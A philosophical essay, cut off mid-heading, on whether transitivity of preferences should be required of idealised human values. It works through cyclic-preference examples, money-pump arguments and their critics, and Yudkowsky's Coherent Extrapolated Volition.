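# Transitivity of Preferences as a Requirement on Idealised Human Values

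## What transitivity requires and what idealised values are

A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Many economists and decision theorists treat transitivity as a condition of rationality, and philosophers have often carried it over into accounts of what people would want if they knew more and thought more carefully. That step is open to dispute because some people seem to have intransitive preferences, and making these transitive requires changing at least one of them. The changed preferences may or may not still describe what the person wants.

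In the standard example, from Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes's *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955), a Mr. S. can have a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). He prefers A to B because the higher rank is worth more to him than $500, and he prefers B to C for the same reason. But he prefers C to A because the $1,000 difference in salary is enough to outweigh rank. His preferences are therefore A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A, where ≻ means strict preference. They form a cycle, a chain of strict preferences that returns to its start.

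Davidson and colleagues conceded that Mr. S. may have a good reason for each individual comparison. They objected to the comparisons as a set, because whichever contract he signs, he would rather have signed another. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a dean who offers the same three contracts and charges $20 for each swap. Philosophers call this kind of scheme a money pump.

### Transitivity, acyclicity and completeness

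Formal work on preference usually begins with a single relation, weak preference. A person weakly prefers X to Y, written X ≽ Y, when they want X at least as much as Y. Strict preference, X ≻ Y, means X ≽ Y without Y ≽ X. Indifference, X ∼ Y, means that both hold. If neither holds, the person has what Gustafsson calls a preferential gap. His example is someone choosing between an apple and an orange who neither prefers one nor regards them as equal. If the apple is made slightly worse, say by charging a penny for it, someone who was indifferent will take the orange, but someone with a gap may still prefer neither.

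Preferences are complete when, for any two options X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. They are acyclic when no chain of strict preferences leads back to its starting point. They are transitive when X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z together imply X ≽ Z. Because this definition uses weak preference, it is more demanding than the everyday version about what someone "prefers". It implies that strict preference and indifference are each transitive, and it rules out cycles. But preferences can be acyclic without being transitive, even with only three options.

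Suppose someone has complete preferences but violates transitivity, with X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z but not X ≽ Z. Completeness then implies Z ≻ X. If the first two preferences are both strict, the three form a cycle like Mr. S's. If either is an indifference, transitivity fails without such a cycle.

Transitivity can also fail without a cycle of strict preferences, when one of the comparisons is an indifference. Suppose a candidate agrees with Mr. S. that A ≻ B and B ≻ C, but thinks an extra $1,000 exactly makes up for two steps in rank, so that A ∼ C. Since C ≽ A and A ≽ B, transitivity requires C ≽ B, but the candidate has B ≻ C.

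Gustafsson gives an example with two indifferences, in which a coffee drinker cares only about taste and prefers sweeter coffee. The drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three. The drinker is therefore indifferent between neighbouring cups but strictly prefers three lumps to one. A health-conscious drinker who chooses less sugar whenever two cups taste the same has cyclic preferences, preferring one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses 1,000 cups, with a difference of one grain of sugar between neighbouring cups.

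Finally, a candidate may prefer A to B and B to C but have no view on how A compares with C. Such a candidate fails transitivity, which requires A ≽ C.

All four patterns violate transitivity, but they differ in what else they violate:

| Preferences | Complete? | Acyclic? | Is strict preference transitive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. S.: A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A | yes | no | no |
| Candidate with a tie: A ≻ B, B ≻ C, A ∼ C | yes | yes | no |
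| Coffee: three lumps ≻ one, neighbours tied | yes | yes | yes |
| Candidate with a gap: A ≻ B, B ≻ C, no ranking of A and C | no | yes | no |

The distinction matters because the complaint that Davidson and colleagues made against Mr. S. applies only to the top row. They defined a rational choice as one that selects an option to which the person prefers no other, and acyclicity guarantees that a finite menu contains such an option. If the person starts at any option and keeps moving to one they strictly prefer, then without a cycle no option comes up twice, so they must eventually reach an option to which they prefer no other. Someone who needs only a defensible choice from each menu therefore doesn't need full transitivity.

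### What a utility function adds

The stronger condition is needed to represent a person's preferences with numbers. A utility function assigns each option X a number u(X) such that X ≽ Y exactly when u(X) ≥ u(Y). On a finite set of options, a person's preferences have a utility function if and only if they are complete and transitive.

Half of this is immediate, because the relation ≥ between numbers is complete and transitive, so preferences that match it must be too. For the other half, we can score each option by the number of options, including itself, that the person weakly prefers it to. If X ≽ Y, then by transitivity the person weakly prefers X to everything they weakly prefer Y to, so X scores at least as high as Y. If X ≻ Y, then X scores strictly higher, because X counts towards its own score but not towards Y's. Completeness ensures that every pair falls under one of these cases,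 so the scores reproduce the preferences.

For a candidate who ranks by prestige alone, with A ≻ B ≻ C and A ≻ C, the jobs score 3, 2 and 1. For Mr. S. they score 2, 2 and 2, since he weakly prefers each job to itself and to one other. The count produces a three-way tie even though he isn't indifferent between any two of the jobs. No other scoring rule could represent his preferences either, because the scores would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible.

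On infinite sets, completeness and transitivity do not guarantee a numerical representation. The usual counterexample, due to the economist Gérard Debreu, is a lexicographic ordering, which ranks options by one continuously varying quantity and uses a second only to break ties. The numbers also represent only the order of preference, so 3, 2 and 1 could be replaced by 300, 2 and 1. Making the size of the differences meaningful requires preferences over lotteries and further axioms.

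Transitivity makes it easier to specify what a person values. A set of 100 options contains 4,950 pairs, but if the person's preferences are complete and transitive, a standard sorting method can recover the entire ranking from fewer than 600 comparisons. Every finite menu then has at least one best option, and the ordinary mathematics of maximisation applies. This convenience is not evidence that the person's preferences are transitive, and a specification that is easy to use can still be wrong about what the person values.

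### Choices, preferences and betterness

Suppose Mr. S. picks job A over job B on Monday, B over C on Tuesday and C over A on Wednesday. His choices form a circle, but his preferences may not. Even if they do, it is a separate question whether A could be better than B, B better than C and C better than A.

Davidson and colleagues noticed that if a preference is nothing more than a particular choice, no one can ever show that Mr. S.'s preferences are intransitive, since each choice may come from a momentary ranking that is transitive. They found it more plausible to treat preferences as dispositions that last over time, with choices as evidence for them. On this view, his three choices are evidence of intransitive preferences, but that conclusion would need another look if it emerged that he had changed his mind about A and C after the first two.

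They also had a reply to those who say that valuations shift with time, which was to count A on Monday and A on Wednesday as different options. That reply depends on the individuation of options, the rule for when two descriptions count as the same option. The rule needs some limit because, as Gustafsson points out, someone free to split options at will could explain away any apparent cycle, and transitivity would then forbid nothing.

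In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson tried to do without the mental notion of preference by proposing to define preference in terms of choice, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy economists have largely not followed him. One reason to resist this definition is that people have preferences they cannot act on. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, borrow Kenneth Arrow's example of a sick person who would prefer to be well even when nothing can make them well.

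Betterness is the relation "better than, all things considered". It differs from preference, since a person can prefer the worse of two things. Greaves and Lederman discuss the narrower relation of being better off, and they find it highly plausible that this relation cannot cycle, so nobody could be better off in situation A than in B, in B than in C, and in C than in A. They find it much easier to believe that somebody might prefer ice cream to pie, pie to cake and cake to ice cream. (They note that the philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin dissent about betterness.) If Greaves and Lederman are right on both counts, a person's actual preferences cannot always determine what is better for that person. Philosophers who want preferences to determine this have to say which preferences they mean.

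### Idealised values

A person's idealised values are usually understood as the preferences they would have under specified improvements, such as fuller information and careful reflection. Heathwood (2016), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, gives the simplest reason for idealising. Someone badly wants a slice of cherry pie, unaware that they have recently developed a severe allergy to cherries. If they knew, they would probably not want the pie, and this informed desire seems the better guide to their interests.

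Henry Sidgwick formulated a view of this kind in the nineteenth century, though he did not finally endorse it, and John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton later developed their own versions. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes the common pattern, the full-information account. Its proponents imagine the actual person with much better knowledge of the world and of what each option would be like, and take some or all of that improved person's preferences to settle what is good for the actual one. Railton refined this by counting what the informed self would want the uninformed self to want. Zhuang (2025) retells his example in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*. Lonnie feels ill and wants milk, but a fully informed Lonnie would know that clear liquids would help, and would want the actual Lonnie to want those. The refinement matters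 because the two selves may enjoy different things. An informed self with an expert palate may love caviar, while the actual person, whose palate is untrained, would get nothing out of it.

Nothing so far involves transitivity, and information alone will not reliably produce it. Mr. S. already knows the ranks and the salaries. A vivid acquaintance with life in each post might change his preferences without making them transitive. So the idealisation needs a further condition. Railton's definition, as Loeb (1995) quotes it, calls for a standpoint "free of cognitive error or lapses of instrumental rationality", which excludes cycles only if a cycle is such a lapse. Greaves and Lederman exclude them more explicitly, by appealing to preferences formed under full information and under conditions of rationality that at least eliminate cycles like the one about desserts. They add that these conditions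 must not rest on prior claims about what is objectively good for the person, because the preferences are meant to determine that.

The extra clause also needs its own defence. David Enoch has challenged philosophers who ground a person's good in that person's desires to explain why they idealise those desires, unless they think idealisation helps to find an independent right answer. Sobel replies that information helps people understand more accurately what their options would be like. That is a good reason to add facts but not to require transitivity, because a person could understand all three contracts perfectly and still rank them in a circle.

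*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known proposal to apply idealisation to artificial intelligence. It suggests that a very powerful AI should first work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had developed further together, and should then act where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky begins with the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in the sense Yudkowsky cares about, Fred wants box B.

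Yudkowsky uses "coherent" to refer to agreement between people, not to the transitivity of each person's preferences. He calls conflict within one person "muddle". Someone is muddled if they would not want a banana on getting one, but would complain indignantly on not getting one. He thought every human being was "inconsistent under reflection", and he did not propose to remove this inconsistency in advance. Instead, muddled wishes carry less weight in the total, and if there is too much muddle and unpredictability, the AI is supposed to stop or call a programmer rather than guess. He also remarked that human psychology "doesn't run on utility functions", so representing it as one already introduces some mismatch.

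### Would be, ought to be, may be made

The statement that idealised preferences are transitive can express three different claims:

- a prediction, that people's preferences would turn out transitive if they were well informed and reflected carefully;
- a norm, that idealised preferences ought to be transitive, so that anyone whose preferences stayed cyclic would be making a mistake;
- a permission, that a procedure for working out someone's values may make them transitive where they are not.

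The prediction is partly empirical, and experiments in which people see their own inconsistencies provide evidence about it. The norm needs a philosophical argument and could hold even if the prediction failed, since Mr. S. might reflect for a year, keep his cycle and be irrational. One could make the prediction true by definition by refusing to call reflection "ideal" until the cycles have gone. But the prediction would then have no content, and the doubt would shift to whether the preferences at the end of the process are still his.

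The permission also does not follow from the norm. Even if Mr. S. ought to get rid of his cycle, that does not settle which preference he should give up or whether anyone else may give it up for him. Reversing A ≻ B leaves the order B, C, A. Reversing B ≻ C leaves C, A, B, and reversing C ≻ A leaves A, B, C. Each repair changes one of the three judgements and puts a different job at the top.

Counting reversed judgements therefore cannot settle which repair to choose, and it is a poor measure of damage in general. The damage that matters is distortion, which is a change to someone's recorded preferences that they would reject, on informed reflection, as a statement of what they want. Suppose a candidate has ranked ten contracts and then learns that the department behind the favourite is about to close. Moving that contract from first place to last reverses nine comparisons, but there is no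 distortion if the candidate agrees with all nine. Scoring all three of Mr. S.'s contracts at 2 reverses no judgements but replaces three strict preferences with ties, and he may well protest that he is not indifferent between any of them.

Yudkowsky's related measure, "distance", is how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person. It is short when the person would readily agree with the wish once someone explained it, and long when their present self would find it incomprehensible. Distortion depends on the person's answer after informed reflection, so a change that takes years of education to appreciate need not distort anything. Distortion also differs from an override, which removes an inconsistency by a rule the person has not accepted but may happen to produce an ordering they would endorse. Mr. S. might reject every transitive ordering of the three jobs even with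 every relevant fact before him, in which case any transitive record of his preferences distorts them, however few judgements it reverses.

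## Why cyclic preferences are thought irrational

The usual argument against cyclic preferences is that someone else can exploit them to make money. Davidson and colleagues gave an early version in their paper about Mr. S. and credited it to Norman Dalkey. The name "money pump" dates from a 1965 chapter by Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Lawrence Phillips.

Suppose Mr. S. holds the full professorship (A). The dean offers to replace it with the assistant professorship (C) for a bribe of $20. Mr. S. prefers C to A, so he pays. For another $20 the dean offers the associate professorship (B), which Mr. S. prefers to C. For a third $20 he offers A, which Mr. S. prefers to B. Mr. S. now has the contract he started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades if Mr. S.'s preferences stay the same.

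### How foresight blocks the standard pump

Mr. S. loses his money because he treats each offer as if it were the last. If he does not know that more offers are coming, his loss is little evidence that he is irrational, since anyone can lose money to a person who knows more. In a fair test, the dean would announce all three offers at the start and say that any refusal ends the dealing.

In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick pointed out that Mr. S. could then see the loss coming and avoid it. He would use backward induction, working out his last choice first and using it to settle the earlier ones. At the third offer he would hold B and would pay $20 for A. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave him with A and $60 poorer, while refusing it would leave him with C and $20 poorer. He prefers C, so he would refuse. The first offer is therefore a choice between keeping A and paying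 $20 for C, and he would pay. This is an ordinary purchase of a job he likes better than the one he had.

Wlodek Rabinowicz found a way around this in 2000 by making the dean persistent. If Mr. S. refuses an offer, the dean repeats it, up to a limit of three offers in total. The final offer is always something Mr. S. prefers to what he holds, so he will accept it. Reasoning backward from there, he accepts every offer and pays to end up with A.

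But in this version, Mr. S. can reach that conclusion only by assuming that he would choose rationally after refusing an offer he ought to have accepted. Such a refusal would itself be irrational, which gives him some reason to doubt that his next choice would be rational. If he expects to choose badly after refusing, his calculation no longer supports the conclusion.

### The Upfront Money Pump

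Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, removed this weakness by putting the payment first. Mr. S. again starts with A and knows all the offers in advance, but now he gets the next offer only if he refuses the current one.

| Offer | If he accepts, he ends with | If he refuses, he expects to end with | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $20 to keep A | A, less $20 | B | accepts |
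| 2. Swap A for B | B | C | accepts |
| 3. Swap A for C | C | A | accepts |

The table is easiest to read from the bottom. If Mr. S. reached the third offer, he would take C, because he prefers it to A. So at the second offer he would be choosing between B now and C later, and he prefers B. The first offer is therefore a choice between A for $20 and B for nothing. If he prefers A to B by more than $20, he pays $20 for a contract that was already his, knowing exactly what would follow.

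Mr. S. doesn't have to trust himself to be rational after a mistake here, because at every stage the recommended move ends the dealing. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz prove the result by contradiction. Suppose it were rational to refuse the first offer. Mr. S. would then reach the second offer having done nothing irrational, so he would still be rational and expect to stay so. Suppose it were rational to refuse that offer too. He would then expect to take C at the third. But he prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer would be irrational, and he would accept B. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to B, and since he prefers A less $20 to B, that refusal is also irrational.

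The sum can be large. If Mr. S. would always pay one cent more for the option he prefers, however much he has already lost, the dean can make a series of a little over 100 million offers, each a cent cheaper than the one before. The first offer is to keep A for $1,000,000.02. Mr. S. accepts because he expects that refusing would get him B for a cent less. The design also works for cycles of any length, with one offer for each option in the cycle.

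Some philosophers still answer the money pump by appealing to foresight. Gustafsson (2024), in *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable*, names Sergio Tenenbaum and Johann Frick as recent examples and restates the upfront pump.

### What the argument assumes

In *Money-Pump Arguments* Gustafsson sets out what the argument needs. Put in terms of Mr. S., the assumptions are these:

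- If he strictly prefers one option to another, he still prefers it when someone makes it slightly worse.
- What it is rational for him to choose at any stage depends only on what he can still bring about from there.
- At any stage he can reach without choosing irrationally, he is rational and expects to be rational at later stages of the same kind.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
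- The dean's scheme is possible.
- If a combination of preferences would force someone to be irrational in one possible situation, that combination is irrational in every situation.

Critics have attacked most of these. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* disputes the claim about small costs. If a dollar is too much, the exploiter can ask for less, but arbitrarily small payments need not exist. The exploiter can also run a lottery in which the victim pays a dollar with some low probability, but arbitrarily small probabilities need not exist either, since someone has to have a physical means of generating them.

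Gustafsson too uses a lottery for people who care only about things that come in indivisible units, so that the exploiter gets the money only some of the time. He adds that the worsened options need only be possible, which answers the point about physical means. The loss can be of anything the person cares about, not just money, and it isn't irrational to give away money one doesn't want.

The objection still holds only for someone who strictly prefers one thing to another but would give up nothing to get it. The health-conscious coffee drinker might be like this, taking the cup with less sugar whenever two taste the same but never sacrificing anything for the difference. The money pump doesn't work on such a person, but it does work on Mr. S., who is weighing differences of hundreds of dollars.

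A more common objection is that nobody meets deans like this. Gustafsson thinks that doesn't matter, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on the situations they happen to face. For the same reason, he isn't troubled by evidence that people don't let others pump them repeatedly. If they escape by changing their preferences, they have learned the argument's lesson.

Other critics object that the argument from exploitability would also condemn someone who simply prefers more money to less, since an endless series of offers can threaten them too. Each offer adds to their winnings, but anyone who accepts them all has to give everything back and pay a fee. Gustafsson replies that rationality can't require this person to accept every offer. If it did, they could foresee the loss at the outset and would have to refuse. They will still have to stop at some sum when they could have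 had a larger one, so he counts only exploitation, not a missed gain, as a sign of irrationality.

### Remembering, refusing and sticking to a plan

The assumption that only what lies ahead matters allows Mr. S. to remember everything. In the standard pump, he can notice that the dean is selling him back his own contract. But the assumption rules out treating a lost opportunity as a reason. When the dean offers A for the last $20, the chance to have A for free has gone, and Gustafsson regards it as a sunk cost. Memory would not help Mr. S. in the upfront pump anyway, because he pays at the first offer, when he has no earlier trades to remember.

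He could also refuse all three upfront offers and keep A and his $20. But he would then be turning down the last offer, in which the dean would swap his A for C at no charge, even though he prefers C to A.

Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, tried to close off this way out with a pump that uses dominance reasoning, which favours an option that does at least as well as the alternatives however things turn out. John Cantwell designed a pump in which every route ends in a payment. Mr. S. picks one of three pairs of contracts and then chooses from it: A minus a payment, or B; B minus a payment, or C; C minus a payment, or A. Whichever pair he picks, he chooses the contract with the payment, although he could have had the same contract free by picking another pair. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz find neither approach quite satisfactory. Cantwell's exploiter can't predict which pair Mr. S. will pick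 and may have to give up a better contract to collect the payment, in which case Mr. S. might end up with something he prefers to what he had.

Refusing as a matter of policy is a form of resolute choice, which Edward McClennen defended. A resolute person carries out their plan even when they would have chosen differently without it. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and argues that none successfully defends cyclic preferences.

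In the boldest reply, Mr. S. acts against his own preference. He prefers C at the third offer but keeps A because that was his plan. Gustafsson objects that Mr. S.'s preferences already reflect everything he cares about, so he would be choosing what he likes less, all things considered. David Gauthier had suggested that following the plan still serves Mr. S.'s ends, since it leaves him better off than if he had never adopted it and had paid the $20. Gustafsson answers that this comparison is no longer relevant by the third offer, when the alternative to following the plan is C.

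Mr. S. might instead change his preferences when he adopts the plan, so that C no longer tempts him. That would save his money, but he would no longer have cyclic preferences. Or he might make himself unable to accept later offers, much as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast. The original scheme doesn't include that option, and if it did, the dean could charge so much for it that Mr. S. would not want it.

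Adding a second-order preference for being steadfast doesn't help either, because the argument starts from Mr. S.'s overall preferences, which already include any concern he has for steadfastness. (Including steadfastness in the outcomes raises the separate question of how finely outcomes may be described.) A policy of keeping to a plan unless he prefers to abandon it makes no difference, because he prefers to abandon it at the third offer.

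Most of these replies are convincing, but the one to the boldest version is easier to resist. Defenders of resolute choice think a plan can make it rational to pass up what one would now prefer. Gustafsson's objection relies on the assumption that present preference determines what it is rational to choose, which is very close to the assumption in dispute. Someone who rejects it can therefore have cyclic preferences without losing money.

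But resolve only helps Mr. S. stick to a plan, not choose one. He could plan to end up with any of the three contracts for free, but he prefers C to A, B to C and A to B, so whichever he chooses, he prefers another. Thomas Schwartz's Uncovered-Choice Rule excludes an option if some alternative is preferred both to it and to everything it is preferred to. The rule excludes A less $20, because Mr. S. prefers A both to it and to B. But it doesn't exclude A, B or C, so his choice among them is still arbitrary.

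Arif Ahmed proposed a related policy called self-regulation. Under this policy, a person avoids, where possible, any option that might lead, through rational choices, to a result they would not have picked from the full list. Mr. S. would not pick A less $20 from the full list, so he refuses the first upfront offer. Gustafsson replies that the proof by contradiction still applies to Mr. S., and also describes a money pump for people who follow this policy.

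In the dean example, Mr. S. has a ticket for a free draw that gives him an equal chance of each of the three contracts. Before the draw, he can pay $20 to rule out any further offers. If he doesn't, the dean will see which contract he has drawn and offer to swap it, for $40, for the one he prefers to it. Mr. S. knows that he would accept in every case. He therefore has an equal chance of ending up with each contract either way, but loses $40 if he refuses to pay now and only $20 if he pays. So he pays, though he could have turned down both deals and kept the free draw. Self-regulation doesn't prevent this, because he would not have chosen either result from the full list of options.

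In this pump, Mr. S. judges gambles by the overall chances they give him. If he compared them draw by draw, he would reach the opposite verdict, because he would prefer the $40 swap whichever contract came up. Gustafsson notes that cyclic preferences make these two ways of comparing gambles conflict, although both look reasonable.

### Intransitivity without a cycle

The arguments above concern strict cycles, but transitivity also rules out some preferences without such cycles. The candidate with a tie, for example, prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. In the upfront pump, this candidate need not accept C at the last offer, so the backward reasoning from that offer to the first payment fails.

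One way to extend the argument is to add a cost that turns the tie into a preference. The candidate prefers A to B by enough to still prefer A less $20 to B. If they consider C exactly as good as A, they should prefer C to A less $20. They then have a strict cycle, preferring B to C, C to A less $20, and A less $20 to B. But this assumes that any cost will break a tie, which is itself a form of transitivity. Someone might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston and remain indifferent if the Boston trip costs a dollar. Gustafsson concedes the point and replies that a tie that survives a small cost behaves like a failure to rank the options, for which he has a separate money-pump argument.

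Gustafsson published a different extension in 2010 that uses gambles. It applies even to a coffee drinker who is indifferent between neighbouring cups but prefers three lumps of sugar to one. Suppose a spinner can stop on red, blue or green, and three tickets pay out in coffee.

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 1 | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |
| Ticket 2 | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
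| Ticket 3 | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |

Compared with ticket 2, ticket 1 gives a better cup on red and an equally good one on blue and green. A dominance principle requires the drinker to prefer a gamble that is never worse and is better on some colour that might come up, so the drinker must prefer ticket 1 to ticket 2. By the same reasoning, the drinker must prefer ticket 2 to ticket 3 because of green, and ticket 3 to ticket 1 because of blue. The drinker now has a strict cycle of preferences among the tickets, which the upfront pump can exploit.

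Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, accepts the dominance principle but doubts that one can always apply it. One problem is that the relevant probabilities are the drinker's own. If the drinker is sure the spinner will never stop on red, whatever its owner claims, the drinker is indifferent between tickets 1 and 2, so there is no strict cycle.

Mongin's more serious objection is that a person's preferences may depend on how the uncertainty turns out. He imagines a rock climber choosing between Mont Blanc (4,810 metres), Monte Rosa (4,633) and Gran Paradiso (4,061) for a climb next year. All three will be equally dull if the climber is in excellent shape, and equally horrendous if the climber is in mediocre shape. The climber cares about height only when in fair shape, and then only if the difference is large enough to notice, as it is between the highest and the lowest.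 In this case, gambles that depend on fitness produce only one strict preference, which isn't enough to make a cycle. Replacing fitness with a coloured spinner doesn't remove the problem, because the climber's fitness is still uncertain whichever colour comes up. Mongin concludes that the extended argument is valid but limited in scope.

A defender could answer by describing the outcomes more fully. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, a final outcome includes everything the person cares about, so "climbing Mont Blanc" is only a partial description and "climbing Mont Blanc in fair shape" is closer to a full one. A spinner could then distribute three climbs in fair shape. The drinker who distrusts the spinner is also a weaker objection if the argument needs only a possible situation in which the drinker trusts it. But the argument is then about preferences between fully described outcomes, and people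 mostly report preferences about things like jobs and mountains. To establish transitivity, Gustafsson also has to show that preferences must be complete, so the case against strict cycles rests on fewer assumptions than the case for transitivity.

### A practical cost or a fault in the preferences

Defenders of the argument think it shows more than that cyclic preferences can be expensive. If that were all it showed, Mr. S. could weigh the risk against his attachment to his preferences and reasonably ignore it. Some critics point out that Mr. S. is sensible to pay the dean at the first upfront offer, because he knows he would not stick with A later and so can't secure it for free. Gustafsson agrees that the payment looks rational given the preferences, but he faults the preferences themselves, since they are the reason Mr. S. can't secure A for free.

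David Lewis said something similar about people whose degrees of belief leave them open to a set of bets that they are bound to lose. He thought their mistake was to hold contradictory opinions about the value of a single transaction, whether or not anyone exploits them. The parallel with Mr. S. is imperfect because his three preferences concern three different pairs of jobs, so he never gives two verdicts on the same pair. Anyone who thinks his preferences conflict has to explain how.

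In 2013 Gustafsson tried to show, without appealing to any trades, that cyclic preferences are irrational. His argument resembles Davidson and colleagues' complaint that no single choice from the three contracts would satisfy Mr. S. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, replies that the argument assumes preferences between pairs carry over to a choice among three. Mr. S. might prefer C to A when only those two contracts are available, yet be content with A when all three are. Levy concludes that neither the single choice nor the series of trades reveals a rational defect in cyclic preferences.

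Levy's objection is weaker against the upfront pump, which appeared six years later. At each stage Mr. S. compares only two results, the one he gets by accepting and the one he expects if he refuses, so the argument doesn't depend on what he would choose from all three at once. Levy could still say that a third contract changes how Mr. S. compares the other two, but then Mr. S. has different preferences in different settings, and it is unclear whether he has the stable cycle the argument is about.

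If someone's cycle is stable, the money pump does reveal a kind of fault in his preferences. In some possible situation, they lead him either to pay for what he already has or to turn down something he wants more. That makes them poor guides to action, but it doesn't follow that they misdescribe what he wants.

Whether Mr. S. has a reason to repair his cyclic preferences depends on a wider dispute about coherence. In *Why Be Rational?* (2005), Niko Kolodny doubts that people have any reason to be coherent as such. He argues that when someone feels pressure to make their attitudes coherent, the pressure comes from the reasons they think they have for one of those attitudes. *How Does Coherence Matter?* (2007) makes a similar argument about belief. Evidence that supports a claim doesn't support its denial, so a person who believes both has at least one belief that the evidence doesn't support.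 Kolodny concludes that we don't need to treat the inconsistency as a further fault.

This leaves two possibilities for Mr. S. For every pair of jobs, there may be a fact about which one he has more reason to want, and those facts may form an order. In that case, one of his preferences is mistaken in itself, and the cycle is only a symptom of that mistake. Alternatively, his reasons may permit him to prefer either job in each pair. Each of his preferences is then permissible by itself, and on Kolodny's approach it is hard to say what is wrong with having all three.

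In *Fitting Things Together* (2021), Alex Worsnip thinks something can be wrong even then. He distinguishes substantive rationality, which is responding to one's reasons, from structural rationality, which is having attitudes that fit together, and he denies that either reduces to the other. On his account, a set of attitudes is incoherent if it is part of their nature that anyone who holds them all is disposed to give one up when they see plainly that they hold them all. Incoherence gives a person reason to rule out the combination when deliberating, but no reason for or against any single attitude in it.

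Worsnip's view fits the freer version of Mr. S. better, since it explains how three permissible preferences could make an impermissible set. But it makes incoherence depend on how people are disposed to respond. If Mr. S. could consider all three preferences clearly and together and feel no inclination to revise any of them, either he doesn't really have those preferences or the combination isn't incoherent by Worsnip's test.

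### Which preference has to go

If the argument succeeds, Mr. S. ought to avoid the combination of preferences that makes up his cycle. Philosophers call such a requirement wide in scope, because it applies to the whole set of attitudes and a person can satisfy it by changing any one of them. Gustafsson words his own principle this way, as a ban on a "combination of preferences".

A narrow requirement would go further. Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C would have to prefer A to C. Mr. S. prefers A to B and B to C, so he would have to prefer A to C. He also prefers B to C and C to A, so he would have to prefer B to A. And since he prefers C to A and A to B, he would have to prefer C to B. If he made all three changes, he would prefer A to C, C to B and B to A, which is the same cycle in reverse, so he would still violate the requirement.

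Kolodny has criticised wide-scope requirements in other cases, such as that of someone who believes they ought to do something but doesn't intend to do it. This person seems to be under pressure to form the intention, and dropping the belief to restore coherence looks like cheating. There is no similar reason for Mr. S. to revise one of his preferences rather than another, because each stands in the same relation to the other two, and the dean can start the upfront pump from any of the three contracts.

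The money-pump argument therefore can't justify recording one idealised ranking of the jobs instead of another. The argument against strict cycles also doesn't require reversing a preference, because replacing any one of the three preferences with indifference would also break the cycle.

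## When the reasons change with the comparison

Rank decides two of Mr. S.'s three comparisons and salary decides the third. Many cycles arise this way. The person uses one intelligible method throughout but compares only two options at a time, and what matters most in one pair may not matter most in the next. Two such methods are choosing the option that is better on most criteria and taking into account the regret one might feel about passing up the other option.

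### Letting the criteria vote

The mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. He described each candidate by three facts:

| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
| C | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

Candidate A beats B on intelligence and wealth, B beats C on intelligence and looks, and C beats A on looks and wealth. A student who always picks the candidate ahead on more criteria will therefore prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Bar-Hillel and Margalit report in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* that 17 of the 62 students had this cycle and none had the opposite one. Twenty-one of the other 45 ranked the candidates from most to least intelligent.

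The direction of the cycles is better evidence than their number. Three yes-or-no choices can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so 62 students tossing coins would produce about 15 cycles. But those cycles could run in either direction, and the chance that 17 would all run the same way is 1 in 65,536. May inferred that the 17 students were using majority rule. The choices were hypothetical, and more controlled laboratory tests are needed to show how common such cycles are.

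In 1785 Condorcet showed that three voters, each with a transitive ranking, can produce majorities for A over B, B over C and C over A. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, found the same pattern within individuals. He argued that in many economic situations utility theory can't describe people's preferences even approximately, because preferences based on numerous criteria will sometimes be circular.

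Counting criteria ignores how much better one candidate is than another, so the gap between poor and well off counts for no more than the gap between intelligent and very intelligent. This is more excusable in a committee, where it is hard to weigh one member's loss against another's gain. Someone choosing a spouse can ask how much money matters to them compared with looks. The 45 students without cycles presumably either did this or let a single criterion decide.

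It isn't always possible to do better, though. Bar-Hillel and Margalit imagine someone comparing two options on a dozen criteria that seem equally important, knowing only which option is ahead on each. Choosing an option that is ahead on eleven would be very tempting, but with twelve options this rule can produce a cycle too, in which each option beats the next on eleven criteria and the last beats the first on eleven.

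Bar-Hillel and Margalit compare rules like this to rounding in arithmetic. People use them because putting a separate value on every option is hard work, but the rule may reverse a few close comparisons. If May's students were using their rule as a shortcut in this way, they may have had transitive preferences that more thought would have revealed. Their cycles would not then be part of their idealised values.

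But perhaps a student has no settled view about how much wealth makes up for plain looks, and further thought would not produce one. If this student gives the criteria equal weight and knows only the order of the candidates on each, the obvious transitive alternative is a three-way tie, because each candidate comes first on one criterion, second on another and third on another. As with Mr. S.'s contracts, the tie would replace three strict preferences with indifference. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn believes that reasonable people sometimes have cyclic preferences that "account for their true feelings", and he considers the general aversion to such preferences unjustified. (He is talking about preference, and whether things that are good in several ways can also be better than one another in a circle is a separate question.)

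### Anticipating regret

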